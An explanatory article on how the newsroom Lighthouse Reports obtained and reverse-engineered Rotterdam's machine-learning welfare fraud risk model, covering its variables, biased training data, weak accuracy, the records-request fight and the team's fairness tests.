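# How Lighthouse Reports obtained and reverse-engineered Rotterdam's welfare risk model

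## How Rotterdam's model scored welfare recipients, 2017 to 2021

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each of about 30,000 people a risk score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the person was receiving benefits unlawfully, and the city called in those with the highest scores. Most of what the public knows about the model comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the newsroom's technical account of its two-year investigation, and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the accompanying magazine story. The reporters obtained the source code, the trained model file and, through a mistake by the city, the training data, which consisted of records of past investigations. With these they could run the model and test how it scored different groups.

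### What the model was for

In August 2016, the consulting firm Accenture and the Hogeschool Rotterdam, a local university of applied sciences, began work on a first version of the model for the city. Rotterdam took over development in 2018. According to the city's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project aimed to reduce erroneous payments and make better use of investigators' time, so that they would catch more violators and bother fewer people who followed the rules. The project team estimated that the city could save about €2 million a year if it carried out about 3,000 checks a year on the people with the highest scores.

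Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their living situation or finances. A *heronderzoek*, or re-examination, checks whether they have done so. Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) insisted in a written answer that it is a periodic interview and not a fraud investigation. A committee convened by the foundation Algorithm Audit accepts in its advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne et al., 2023), that on paper a fraud case is a separate procedure, which officials open only on concrete evidence. The committee adds that an invitation can still come across as an accusation, and that people find it stressful.

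After an invitation, some people only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had investigators in their homes. According to WIRED, one mother said officials went through her laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children, and an official review later upheld her complaint. Small errors could lead the city to cut a benefit, end it or demand money back. In a 2017 trial of the model, the average repayment demand among people with high scores was €2,576.

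Accounts of the system give different figures for how many people were investigated. The top 10 percent of 30,000 recipients is 3,000 people, but Lighthouse Reports puts the number investigated at 1,000 to 1,500 a year. The 10 percent comes from the city's code, which treated the highest-scoring tenth as high risk when testing whether some groups were over-represented there. The city used the ranking to select people for investigation, with no fixed cutoff. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database, the city decided each year how many people to invite and skipped those it had investigated recently.

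In the 2017 trial, officials also removed 242 of 700 names from the lists before any investigation began. Of these, 85 people had already left welfare, the city had suspended the benefits of another 85, and 31 had recently been checked. At that rate, 1,500 investigations would require nearly 2,300 names. The rate was probably higher than usual because the trial used six-month-old benefit data. A person in the top tenth was therefore a likely candidate for investigation, but was not certain to be investigated in any given year.

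### From one decision tree to a risk score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a number. Each tree in Rotterdam's model had up to nine questions. A tree with nine questions has ten leaves, so a single tree could sort welfare recipients into at most ten groups.

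In one of the real trees, which anyone can view in a public interface to the model, one path follows a hypothetical person who had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days (about twelve and a half years) and has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results" on file. The halves separate whole numbers, so a person with four such write-ups takes a different branch from a person with five. After a few more branches, the path ends at a leaf with the value 0.0066.

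On its own that value means very little. The training procedure builds the trees in sequence. It starts from a crude prediction, compares it with the recorded outcomes of past investigations and fits a small tree to the errors. It adds that tree's output to the prediction, works out what errors remain, and fits the next tree to those. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees. To score a new person, the software runs that person's data through all of them, sums the 500 leaf values and scales the total to a number between 0 and 1. In the textbook version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes, the scaling works like this:

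risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), where F = a starting value + the sum of the leaf values

Under this formula, a leaf value of 0.0066 would raise someone's risk score from 0.500 to about 0.502. A high score results from hundreds of adjustments of this size, some up and some down.

No variable has a fixed effect on the score in such a model, because the questions applied to a person depend on the answers to earlier ones. WIRED illustrates this with a simplified tree that splits on gender first. Women then go through questions about relationships, children and housing, while men go through a different set. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's. The whole model has up to 4,500 questions, so an official could not have told a recipient in plain words why the score was high. El Aazani and colleagues point out that the best available explanation would be that a certain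 number of trees had flagged the person because of age and a certain number because of living arrangements. They consider this reason enough for cities to avoid the method.

The same committee calls the method xgboost, a software implementation of gradient boosting. Lighthouse Reports, whose reporters ran the model file, uses the general name. The two names could both be correct, but the difference matters because the 2018 project report by Gemeente Rotterdam lists "Gradient Boosting Models" and "XGBoost" as separate candidates, alongside random forests and single decision trees. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the chosen method may have changed. Both methods add up the outputs of many decision trees in the same way.

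### The 315 variables

The model used 315 variables about each person. All of them came from the city's own records, held in the system that administers benefits and the system caseworkers use to track people's progress towards a job.

Some variables were demographic, such as age, gender and number of children. Others covered relationships and housing, including the number of days with a partner, the number of roommates, the district and the time spent at the current address. A large group counted a person's dealings with the city, such as emails they had sent and appointments they had missed. Other fields recorded debts, addiction, psychological problems and whether the person played sports.

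This list is hard to reconcile with the Algorithm Register's statement that the algorithm did not process information such as "nationality, age or health status". Nationality was absent, but age was an input, and by far the most important one in the city's own evaluations. On health, El Aazani and colleagues found ADHD and visits to a psychologist among the variables they reviewed.

Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among the 315 variables either, but about 20 of the variables dealt with language. They recorded how well a person spoke, wrote and understood Dutch, whether the person had met the language requirement that comes with Dutch welfare, and how many appointments had been about that requirement. Language skill can act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

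One of these fields held a numerical code for the language a person spoke, from a list of 265. About half the people in the training data had the code 0, and Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told the reporters that the city did not know what 0 meant. The model still used the field. One of its rules tests whether the code is above 0.5, which separates people with code 0 from everyone else.

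Another 54 variables, 17 percent of the total, came from caseworkers' judgements of things like a person's appearance, perseverance or ability to convince others. Converting these judgements into numbers removed most of their meaning. Where a caseworker could type a free comment, the system stored a 1 if the field contained any text and a 0 if it was empty. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" both became a 1, so they had the same effect on the score. According to WIRED, the manual for caseworkers did not mention that their notes fed a risk model, so it gave them no warning that even a kind comment might count against the person.

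In the version the city tried out in 2017, the nine variables that dominated the predictions were almost all administrative, such as registrations, appointments and how much of a person's profile a caseworker had filled in. The project team took this as a sign that the model was using knowledge scattered across thousands of small records. It also raised the possibility that people in frequent contact with the city broke the rules no more often than others but were more likely to be caught.

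### The people in the training data

A model of this type must be trained on past cases with known outcomes. Rotterdam's training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

The word "fraud" is misleading here because the definition Gemeente Rotterdam gave in 2018 counted a case as positive if the investigation had led to a repayment demand, or to the benefit being ended or adjusted. The project team had considered predicting deliberate fraud but decided against it because the available records could not always establish intent. Someone who misread a form and someone who hid a job for years therefore got the same label. The rule as written also did not distinguish reductions in benefit from increases. WIRED blames this mixture for some of the model's weakness, because the training procedure had to find what people who make paperwork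 errors and people who cheat have in common, which may not be much.

The team caught one serious error early. In a first version of the model, people whose recorded place of residence was Suriname or Breda appeared unusually likely to be in breach. The pattern was real but useless for prediction, because investigators had most likely entered those places after discovering where the people really lived. The team then wrote a script, nicknamed Tardis, that reconstructed what the city had known about each person just before the investigation started.

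The people in the training data were not a representative sample, and no script could correct that. About half of them were labelled as having a violation, whereas random checks had found one in only about 21 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. The gap arose because many investigations began with a reason for suspicion, such as an anonymous tip. Others came from theme checks, in which the city investigated a whole category of people, such as all the men in one postcode area. The records of earlier rounds include 3,957 investigations of men who lived alone. Only part of the training data came from random selection, and de Rotte declined to give the reporters details of how each person had been selected.

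Such a mixture can produce associations that do not exist in the population. Suppose that 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It also investigates 1,000 women, all after tips from neighbours, and finds 500 violations because half of the tips are right. Women then look two and a half times as likely as men to break the rules. A model trained on the data will give women higher risk scores, and no one could detect the mistake from the data alone. Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups, if any, this had affected in Rotterdam, but its reporters considered some such distortion very likely given how the city had assembled the data.

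Recipients under 27 made up 6.93 percent of the city's welfare population, so a representative set of 12,707 people would contain about 880 of them, but the training data contained only 52. The model therefore had only a few dozen cases from which to learn about people in their early twenties, even though age mattered more to the score than any other variable. The shortage does not by itself discredit how the model treated differences between older ages, such as 35 and 55, for which it had far more data.

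Yearly retraining could make such distortions worse, because each round of investigations supplied data for the next. As early as the 2017 trial, the project team warned of a self-reinforcing loop in which the same people would come up repeatedly and find it hard to escape suspicion. All 151 people in the trial's high-score group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 30.6 percent of a randomly chosen group. For 88.1 percent of the high-score group, no violation had been found in the earlier case.

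### How well the model predicted

The reporters never received the labels, so they could not measure the model's accuracy. They found two results in the city's own evaluation that seem to conflict. The model was 50 percent more accurate than selecting people at random, but its ROC curve ran close to the line that represents chance.

An ROC curve shows how a model's results change as the cutoff score for high risk is lowered. The vertical axis gives the share of actual violators above the cutoff, and the horizontal axis gives the share of everyone else above it. A very good model flags nearly all the violators before it flags anyone else, so its curve rises steeply towards the top left corner. If the scores are unrelated to violations, the two shares grow at the same pace and the curve is a straight diagonal. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, looked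 at Rotterdam's curve for Lighthouse Reports and called the model "essentially random guessing".

Whether this is consistent with the model beating random selection by 50 percent depends on what the 50 percent measures. It is unlikely to be accuracy in the technical sense, the share of all predictions that are correct. If 21 percent of people are in violation, flagging a tenth of everyone at random gives about 73 percent correct predictions, and a 50 percent improvement on that would exceed 100 percent. In a data set split evenly between violators and others, accuracy could rise from 50 to 75 percent, but the ROC curve would then be far above the diagonal.

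The hit rate, the share of violators among the people at the top of the list, is a better candidate. The project team had used it to judge its models since the first tests in 2016. This is an inference, because the 2018 report by Gemeente Rotterdam describes earlier versions of the model, but the numbers fit. If random checks find 21 violators per 100 people, a hit rate 50 percent higher means 31 or 32. Applied to the top tenth of the list, such a model would flag 15 percent of all violators and a little under 9 percent of everyone else, and a point at 9 across and 15 up lies very near the diagonal. Both results can therefore be true of the same weak model. Mitchell's phrase fairly describes how well the model could tell one person from another, but it is somewhat too harsh on the top of the list. Investigators would have found more violations there than by choosing people at random, though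 they would have found nothing wrong with about 68 of every 100 people they called in.

The 2017 trial remains the best direct test of the model, though it used an early version. Investigators examined 151 people drawn from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 drawn at random from all recipients, without knowing which group each person was in. They ended or reclaimed benefits in 40.4 percent of the high-score cases and 30.7 percent of the random ones. If the scores had no predictive value, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.13). The groups differed much more clearly in terminated benefits (22.5 against 8.9 percent), while repayment demands were about equally common in both.

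Gemeente Rotterdam concluded from this that the model worked. The claim has some support on terminations. But the team had also noticed that people with high scores were more likely to leave welfare for work or study (8 percent versus 3 percent). It suspected that the model was partly picking out people who were about to leave anyway.

The city said it tested the model on past investigations held back from training, according to *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021), a set of parliamentary questions with the government's answers. The people in those investigations had been selected through the same tips and theme checks as the people in the training data, so the test could not expose errors caused by the selection itself. Finding those errors required investigations of randomly chosen people, and in 2018 the team had set aside 500 for this purpose.

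### The 2021 audit and the suspension

Criticism of the model became public on 15 April 2021, when the city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report on the city's use of algorithms. The auditors found that responsibility for the welfare model was poorly organised and that nobody could retrace the ethical choices behind it. Recipients could not find out what part the model had played in an invitation. The auditors also warned that low literacy could serve as a proxy and lead to biased outcomes, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations. Within days, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to halt risk profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful.

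The city defended itself by citing an earlier internal audit, which had found that the developers had thought carefully about bias. According to Bouchallikh and colleagues, the city said the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. This does not answer the Court of Audit's objection to variables that stand in for protected characteristics. It is also not quite accurate, because the model used gender, which Dutch equal treatment law protects.

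Sources largely agree on why Rotterdam stopped using the model but differ on when. WIRED links the decision to critical outside review, and the city told Lighthouse Reports that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. Gemeente.nu, a trade publication for local government, reports that the city switched the model off immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the parliamentary answers of 3 June 2021, in which the government left it to Rotterdam to decide whether to stop. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021, while the Algorithm Register gives February 2022 as the official end date. The city may have stopped drawing names from the list some months before it formally retired the model.

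## How the reporters obtained the files and what they published, 2021 to 2023

Lighthouse Reports began its investigation in 2021, the year the Court of Audit criticised the model. The reporters wanted to test what the city and its contractor, Accenture, had said about it. Accenture had promised in 2017 that the technology would bring "unbiased citizen outcomes", and its white paper on the project put the phrase in large block letters. In 2021 Richard Moti, a Rotterdam alderman, told the public broadcaster VPRO that there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the algorithm. The reporters wrote in *How We Did It* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) that Accenture had done them a favour by making such clear claims.

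Most earlier investigations of this kind had worked from a system's outputs. The best known, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, examined the scores that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Outputs can show that one group scores higher than another, but they seldom show why. The Lighthouse team therefore set out to get everything from the training data to the finished model.

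### The requests

The team sent more than 100 public records requests to government bodies across Europe. The number of countries is eight in the Pulitzer Center account and a dozen in Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

The reporters wrote a request template that listed each part of a model's life cycle separately, because each part reveals something different. Training data can show whether the people a model learned from resemble the people it scores. The source code shows which choices the developers made by hand, and the model file can be used to work out which groups score higher. The template also covered the list of variables, performance evaluations, technical documentation, caseworkers' manuals and privacy impact assessments, in which an agency sets out the risks it sees in its own system. The reporters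 rated the manuals and privacy assessments easy to get, the code and model file hard, and the training data very hard.

The reporters usually began by asking the press office a few harmless questions, such as what the software was called and what kinds of data it used. Gabriel Geiger, who led the work at Lighthouse, describes three rounds of requests after that in mySociety's *How Access to Information can help us understand AI decision making*, the transcript of a panel discussion. The first is for standard paperwork, the second for manuals, variables and evaluations, and the third for code, training data and the model itself.

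Uncooperative agencies tended to cut off contact once they understood that the reporters meant to audit their systems. They could also reject or delay a broad request on procedural grounds. A narrow request was harder to refuse, and the documents it produced helped the reporters word the next one precisely. If the agency later refused to release the code, the reporters still had material to publish.

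The drawback was that Dutch authorities often take six months to answer, so three rounds can take a year and a half. The team had also lost months at the start by sending the same request to every country. Dutch law, for example, requires a request to be for a specific document, so a general question about an agency's software does not count.

### The first release and the missing file

Rotterdam was more open than the other agencies from the start. In response to the first request, it released the source code used to train the model, the list of variables with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for the city's data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, which accompanied a joint story with VPRO, calls this a voluntary disclosure and a welcome step.

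VPRO's programme Argos published its story on 18 December 2021. The lower house of parliament cited it in questions to the government, asking how municipalities check that such an algorithm is proportionate (Tweede Kamer, 2021). By then the reporters had documents showing that since 2018 the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. The reporters also assessed the system's data quality, reliability, transparency and accuracy, but they called this a partial audit because the city had not released key material such as the training data.

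The first release also lacked the trained model. The source code contained the instructions for training it but not the 500 trees, because the training procedure derives their questions and leaf values from the data and saves them in a separate model file. For example, the procedure set the cutoff of 4,550 days at the same address based on the records of past investigations. With the code alone, the reporters could see that gender was an input but not whether being a woman raised or lowered someone's score.

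When the reporters searched the code, they noticed that a file called finale_model.rds was missing. It was in a format that the programming language R uses to store objects. They spent the next year trying to get it.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The city refused to release the model file, citing an exemption for documents whose disclosure would make it harder to detect crimes or administrative offences. It argued that people who broke the rules could study the model and change their details to get a lower score. According to the Pulitzer Center, every other country in the investigation relied on the same exemption.

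The reporters replied that most of the characteristics in the model were impossible or nearly impossible to change. Their main example was age, the most influential variable. They also cited academic work on the gaming argument, which they consider "completely baseless" for the systems they investigated.

The reply works well for age and gender, and fairly well for things that take great effort to change, such as fluency in Dutch, but it does not work for every variable. A recipient can send the city fewer emails, keep every appointment or avoid telling a caseworker about a sport. With the model file, a technically skilled person could test such changes one by one to see which lowered the score. Recipients can also ask the city for the data it holds on them, so they would not have to guess their starting values.

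Even so, the city had a weak case for withholding the file. It had already released the variables and their relative importance, so anyone hoping to cheat could tell which ones mattered most. It also still selected some people at random and others through theme checks, and a low risk score did not protect anyone from either. Most importantly, the city had stopped using the model by the appeal hearing in September 2022, so knowing how to game it would be useless unless its successor worked in a similar way.

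The city was still developing a replacement, which could have resembled the old model. Lighthouse Reports compared the variable lists and found that about 70 percent of the variables in the 2020–2021 version had also been in the 2017–2018 version. But the city could have dealt with this risk by changing the new model, without keeping the old one secret.

### Two failed compromises and a hearing

While the appeal was under way, the reporters also negotiated directly with city officials. At one point the city agreed to create synthetic data, artificial records resembling the real ones, on which the reporters could train their own model. This would have protected the welfare recipients' privacy, but the reporters' model would have been different from the city's. If it had treated women more harshly than men, the city could have said that its own model did not.

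At another point the city agreed to let the reporters run tests on the real training data in what they call the city's "basement", on a computer with no network connection. They could have taken away only aggregate results. These tests would have provided better evidence about the real system, but the reporters would have needed the city's permission for every follow-up test, and outsiders could not have repeated any of them.

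Each time, the city withdrew just before a final agreement. During the long silences that followed, the reporters filed new requests and received a few more documents.

This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the city's own review of how it governs algorithms suggests that confusion may have played a part. The review, *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), found that information requests about algorithms caused uncertainty and fear among officials. It was often unclear who had to answer them, and each discussion had to start again with what an algorithm was. The city still had no guideline on when to share code or when to invite a requester to view a system on site. The review covers such requests in general, but without a guideline, officials could easily have made an offer that colleagues later overruled.

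In September 2022 the reporters presented their case to an independent committee that would decide whether the city had to hand over the file. There was little legal guidance on machine learning models. The chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF, a document format that cannot run a model.

Days after the hearing, the city invited the reporters to a meeting at city hall and agreed to hand over the file. It contained the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021, the last before the suspension. The timing suggests that the city released the file by agreement rather than under a ruling that other requesters could cite.

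The two sides explain the city's decision differently. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED write that the city was facing possible court action. In the Pulitzer Center account, the reporters give much of the credit to the informal negotiations and doubt that they would have got the file otherwise. De Rotte, speaking for the city, said it wanted to be open and to learn from others. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, the executive said it had been completely transparent towards Lighthouse.

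The city had refused the reporters' requests for a year, which contradicts the executive's claim, and the timing suggests that the hearing mattered. Still, the city released the file before the committee decided whether to force it to, and no other agency the reporters approached gave them as much.

Rotterdam also could not claim that its model was a private company's trade secret, because the city had developed it in-house since 2018. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, a column for the news site The Markup, that American agencies regularly refuse such requests on that ground.

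### The accidental disclosure

The city never agreed to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent the reporters histograms, which are bar charts, showing how the values of each variable were distributed. One showed how long people had lived at their current address.

Rotterdam sent the histograms in an HTML file, the format used for web pages. Anyone who has such a file can read its code. The code needed only the height of each bar to draw the histograms, but it also contained the individual records used to make them. The city had therefore sent the reporters the training data it was refusing to release.

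The records did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also lacked the labels needed to retrain the model, so the reporters still needed the model file. The city later also refused to release the outcomes of the investigations, citing privacy according to Lighthouse Reports and unspecified legal grounds according to WIRED.

Removing names does not make records like these anonymous, because someone who knew a person might recognise them from hundreds of details about their family, housing, health and dealings with the city. The reporters therefore moved the files to secure storage, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media freedom lawyers. When they later published the risk scores of a sample of 1,000 people, they altered each score slightly so that nobody could use an exact score to identify someone.

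The reporters decided to keep the data for their analysis and delete it after publication. They relied on the exceptions for journalism in European data protection law, and also argued that there was a strong public interest in examining a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation. The city confirmed the leak, said that it "should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer. In its response to the findings, the city asked the reporters to delete the data.

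The reporters' justification for using the real records depends partly on how much they needed them, and they concede that the experiment would have been possible without them. They could have invented people, entered their details and compared the scores. But histograms describe one variable at a time. They can show how many people are under 30 and how many have adult children, but not that hardly anyone under 30 has adult children. People invented from histograms could easily have had combinations of traits that do not occur in real life, and the model's scores for them would have meant little. Using real records reduced this problem, which is a good reason for having used them, although the welfare recipients had no say in the decision.

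### Review and publication

The team asked computer scientists, statisticians and human rights experts to review its methods before it ran the tests and again afterwards, before publication. Lighthouse Reports names ten reviewers, including Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University and Cynthia Liem of Delft University of Technology. Dhruv Mehrotra, a data reporter at WIRED, looked for weaknesses in the analysis. The team also added a footnote to every number in the story and the methodology, giving the result behind it.

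The review was more thorough than is usual in journalism, but less independent than a scientific journal's review. The reporters chose the reviewers, and two of the reviewers, Margaret Mitchell and Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva, also appear in the WIRED story as critics of the system.

The reporters then gave the city three weeks to respond to the methodology and results, though subjects of investigations often get only days or hours. The city called the findings "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable".

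Lighthouse Reports published the investigation on 6 March 2023, with a four-part series in WIRED and stories by the Dutch outlets Vers Beton, Follow the Money and VPRO Argos. It also published its methodology and put the experiment's materials and results on GitHub. It supplied a synthetic data set in place of the real training data, which stayed private.

| Item | How the reporters obtained it | Published? |
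|---|---|---|
| Source code | First release by the city | Yes |
| Variable list | First release by the city | Yes |
| Performance evaluations | First release by the city | Yes |
| Data scientists' handbook | First release by the city | Yes |
| Caseworkers' scoring guidelines | Records requests | Yes |
| Privacy impact assessment | Records requests | Yes |
| Model file | Agreement after the September 2022 hearing | Yes |
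| Histograms | Sent by the city in place of the training data | One, as an image in the methodology |
| Training data | Left by mistake in the histogram file | No, replaced by synthetic data |
| Labels | Never obtained | No |

With these files, anyone who can use R can run the model and repeat the tests on the synthetic data, but nobody outside the city can check whether the people with high scores had broken the rules. *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a Delft University of Technology thesis that used the published materials, lists the synthetic data and the lack of real labels among its limitations. The suspicion_machine repository was still public on Lighthouse Reports' GitHub page in November 2025. The team also shared its request template through the Pulitzer Center guide in July 2023.

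The artist and programmer Sam Lavigne, with help from Amy Qu, built a web interface to the model in English and Dutch for readers who do not program. It presents all 315 variables as a form. When a visitor submits the form, the model runs live and returns a risk score and the path through each of the 500 trees. Lavigne wanted to give people direct access to the model and show its complexity instead of simplifying it. Visitors can view the trees as diagrams or read them as one long sentence. One such sentence lists more than a hundred conditions, including the number of words a social worker had written and the number of days with a partner, and ends with a risk score of 0.6661.

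## How the tests for unequal treatment were built

With the model file and the training data, the reporters could calculate a risk score for anyone, real or invented, but they still had to decide what would count as unequal treatment. Academics have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness since ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, and many require information that Rotterdam had withheld. Lighthouse Reports chose the two most ambitious definitions it could test with the data it had.

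### Two definitions of parity

Statistical parity holds when the model flags two groups as high risk at equal rates:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The letter d is the model's classification of a person, 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk. G is the person's group, for example 1 for women and 0 for men. The left side is then the share of women above the high-risk threshold, and the right side is the share of men.

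A gap between the two sides may have little to do with gender itself. If the women in the data were younger than the men, and the model gave young people higher scores, women would score higher even if the model ignored gender. Controlled statistical parity, which the academic literature calls conditional statistical parity, removes such differences:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

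C stands for a person's other characteristics, and c for one set of values, such as being 45, having two children and living in the Feijenoord district. The condition holds only if men and women whose other characteristics match have the same chance of being rated high-risk.

The reporters tested all 315 variables. They focused on characteristics that Dutch equal treatment law protects and on others, such as income, that became controversial after the 2019 child benefits scandal, when a damaging campaign against parents on benefits came to light.

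### What the missing labels ruled out

ProPublica had compared errors and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. The equivalent for Rotterdam would be the share of rule-abiding people in each group whom the model flagged. The reporters could not calculate this without labels showing who had broken the rules. They also could not check whether men and women with the same risk score had broken the rules equally often. Lighthouse Reports did have outcome data for a later investigation of risk scoring in welfare, and used them to test for fairness under six definitions.

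Statistical parity is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women break the rules. A model that flags exactly those 250 people makes no mistakes but violates parity, because it flags 10 percent of men and 15 percent of women. A model that flags the same 100 men, plus 100 women who broke no rules, satisfies parity even though it is wrong about every woman it flags.

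The reporters acknowledge that the city built the model to find groups with a higher risk, so some groups were bound to score higher than others. The city has to justify a gap in flagging rates, but the gap does not show that the model was wrong about the group. Even the labels would not have fully settled whether it was wrong, because the recorded violations depend partly on whom the city chose to investigate.

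### Real people and edited copies

To test statistical parity, the reporters scored everyone in the training data and compared the scores of men and women, the only two genders in the model. Women scored 0.01 higher on average.

Controlled statistical parity was harder to test because hardly any man in the data would have a female counterpart with the same values on all the other variables. The reporters therefore made two copies of the dataset, changed the gender field to male for all 12,707 people in one and to female in the other, and left everything else as it was. Running both copies through the model gave each person two scores, and only the gender field could account for a difference between them.

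The average gap in this test was almost 0.02, about twice the gap between real men and women. Other differences between the sexes must therefore have partly offset the effect of gender. One possible difference, Lighthouse Reports suggests, is that women on welfare tend to speak better Dutch.

Researchers usually test this condition differently, by sorting real people into categories that are alike in some relevant respect and comparing groups within each category. Weerts (2026) describes this standard method in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In her invented example, an employer selects 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women with little work experience, but 80 percent of both among experienced applicants. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, applied the method to records from Barcelona's public employment agency.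 Men and women fared about equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79 percent of the men's rate.

The comparison of real men and women describes what happened to them, whereas the edited copies measure how the model responds to one input. A man whose record the reporters changed to female keeps the appointments, relationships and caseworker notes he accumulated as a man. A real woman's file might differ in all of these because she is a woman. Some researchers try to include these effects by making assumptions about what causes what, an approach called counterfactual fairness, which Weerts considers hard to apply in practice. The reporters' test needed no such assumptions but was narrower as a result. If the city had deleted the gender field, the two copies would have been identical and the model would have passed. It could still have given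 women higher scores through other variables, and only the comparison of real men and women would have revealed this.

Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. The formula requires men and women to have equal chances for every set of characteristics c, but an average covers everyone at once. The reporters had both scores for every person, so they could check for such effects person by person.

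### From scores to flagging rates

The reporters adopted the city's high-risk threshold, the top 10 percent of scores. The threshold came from a script that could check for over-representation by gender, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

If the model flags exactly 10 percent of a group, the group is neither over- nor under-represented. Lighthouse Reports divides each group's flagging rate by 10 percent to get a factor that shows how far the group departs from this. The factors for gender, apparently calculated from the edited copies, were 1.13 for women and 0.90 for men. This means that about 1,436 of the 12,707 people (11.3 percent) were above the threshold when everyone was listed as female, and about 1,144 of the same people (9.0 percent) when everyone was listed as male. Women were therefore about 1.25 times as likely to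 exceed the threshold, a gap of 2.3 percentage points.

The published code supports this reading. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* reprints a version of the reporters' analysis script with the student's changes. The script gives every score above the threshold a 1 and every other score a 0, averages these within each group and subtracts 0.1. A factor of 1.13 would appear in its output as an excess of 1.3 percentage points. Dividing women's share of the flagged people by their share of the dataset would give the same factor for real men and women, but in a copy where everyone is female the result would always be 1.

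The threshold came from the training data, where violators were over-represented and scores were higher than among welfare recipients in general. In the script, the cutoff for the top tenth is about 0.697 for the training data and an estimated 0.591 for the city's whole welfare population. Someone with a score of 0.65 would therefore count as low risk in the tests but could have been in the top tenth of the city's list.

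The reporters tried other cutoffs and got substantively similar results, which is good evidence about which groups the model favoured. The size of a factor is less certain because it depends on the cutoff. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher, a cutoff that flags 10 percent of the lower-scoring group flags 14 percent of the other, a ratio of 1.4. If the cutoff flags half of the lower-scoring group, it flags 58 percent of the other, and the ratio falls to 1.16. We therefore cannot use the factor of 1.25 to determine how much more often the city investigated women.

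### What a significance test adds

The reporters also compared average scores with Student's t-tests. A t-test calculates how likely it is that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers normally need it because they have measured only a sample of the population they want to draw conclusions about.

Rotterdam's trained model always gives the same record the same score, so the measured gap between the male and female copies of the records is exact for those 12,707 people. A t-test can only help to judge whether a similar gap would appear among other people like them. Even that is uncertain, because the city did not select the people in the training data at random.

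With so many records, almost any gap is statistically significant. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average difference of 0.0025 between two groups of 12,707 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Weerts warns that in large datasets even a difference of 0.001 in selection rates can be significant, and that researchers must then ask whether it matters in practice. Galdón-Clavell reports the size of each gap and the number of people in each group alongside the significance test. Lighthouse Reports calls the gender gap small but statistically significant, and its size is more informative than its significance.

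The reporters' methodology mentions paired t-tests, which use the difference between each person's two scores. But the script in the thesis calls pairwise_t_test, which compares every pair of groups and by default ignores which records belong to the same person. For edited copies of the same people, this function is normally less sensitive than a paired test, so it is unlikely to have made the results look more significant than they were.

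### Keeping the edited records possible

For the many variables with more than two values, the reporters made one copy of the dataset per value. If a variable had hundreds or thousands of values, they picked only a few. For the number of days at the current address, they used 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

The reporters decided against ranges such as 11 to 100 days at an address because the trees split people at exact cutoffs. One tree, for example, has a cutoff of 4,550 days, so a range from 4,000 to 5,000 days would mix people from both branches and make the effect harder to see. Exact values avoid this problem but can miss cutoffs. All five values the reporters chose are below 4,550 days, so the test could not have shown what happens when someone crosses that cutoff. Exact values also made it harder to compare real people, since very few have lived at an address for exactly 1,000 days.

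Some variables cannot change alone. From the city's source code and the training data, the reporters worked out more than 130 dependencies, which they call business rules. One field, for example, recorded whether a person was a parent and another recorded the number of children. Changing only the first would have created parents with no children. The reporters changed both together:

| Copy of the dataset | Parent | Number of children |
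|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 |

The test therefore measures the joint effect of the two fields. Their separate effects would mean little, because no real person could change one without changing the other.

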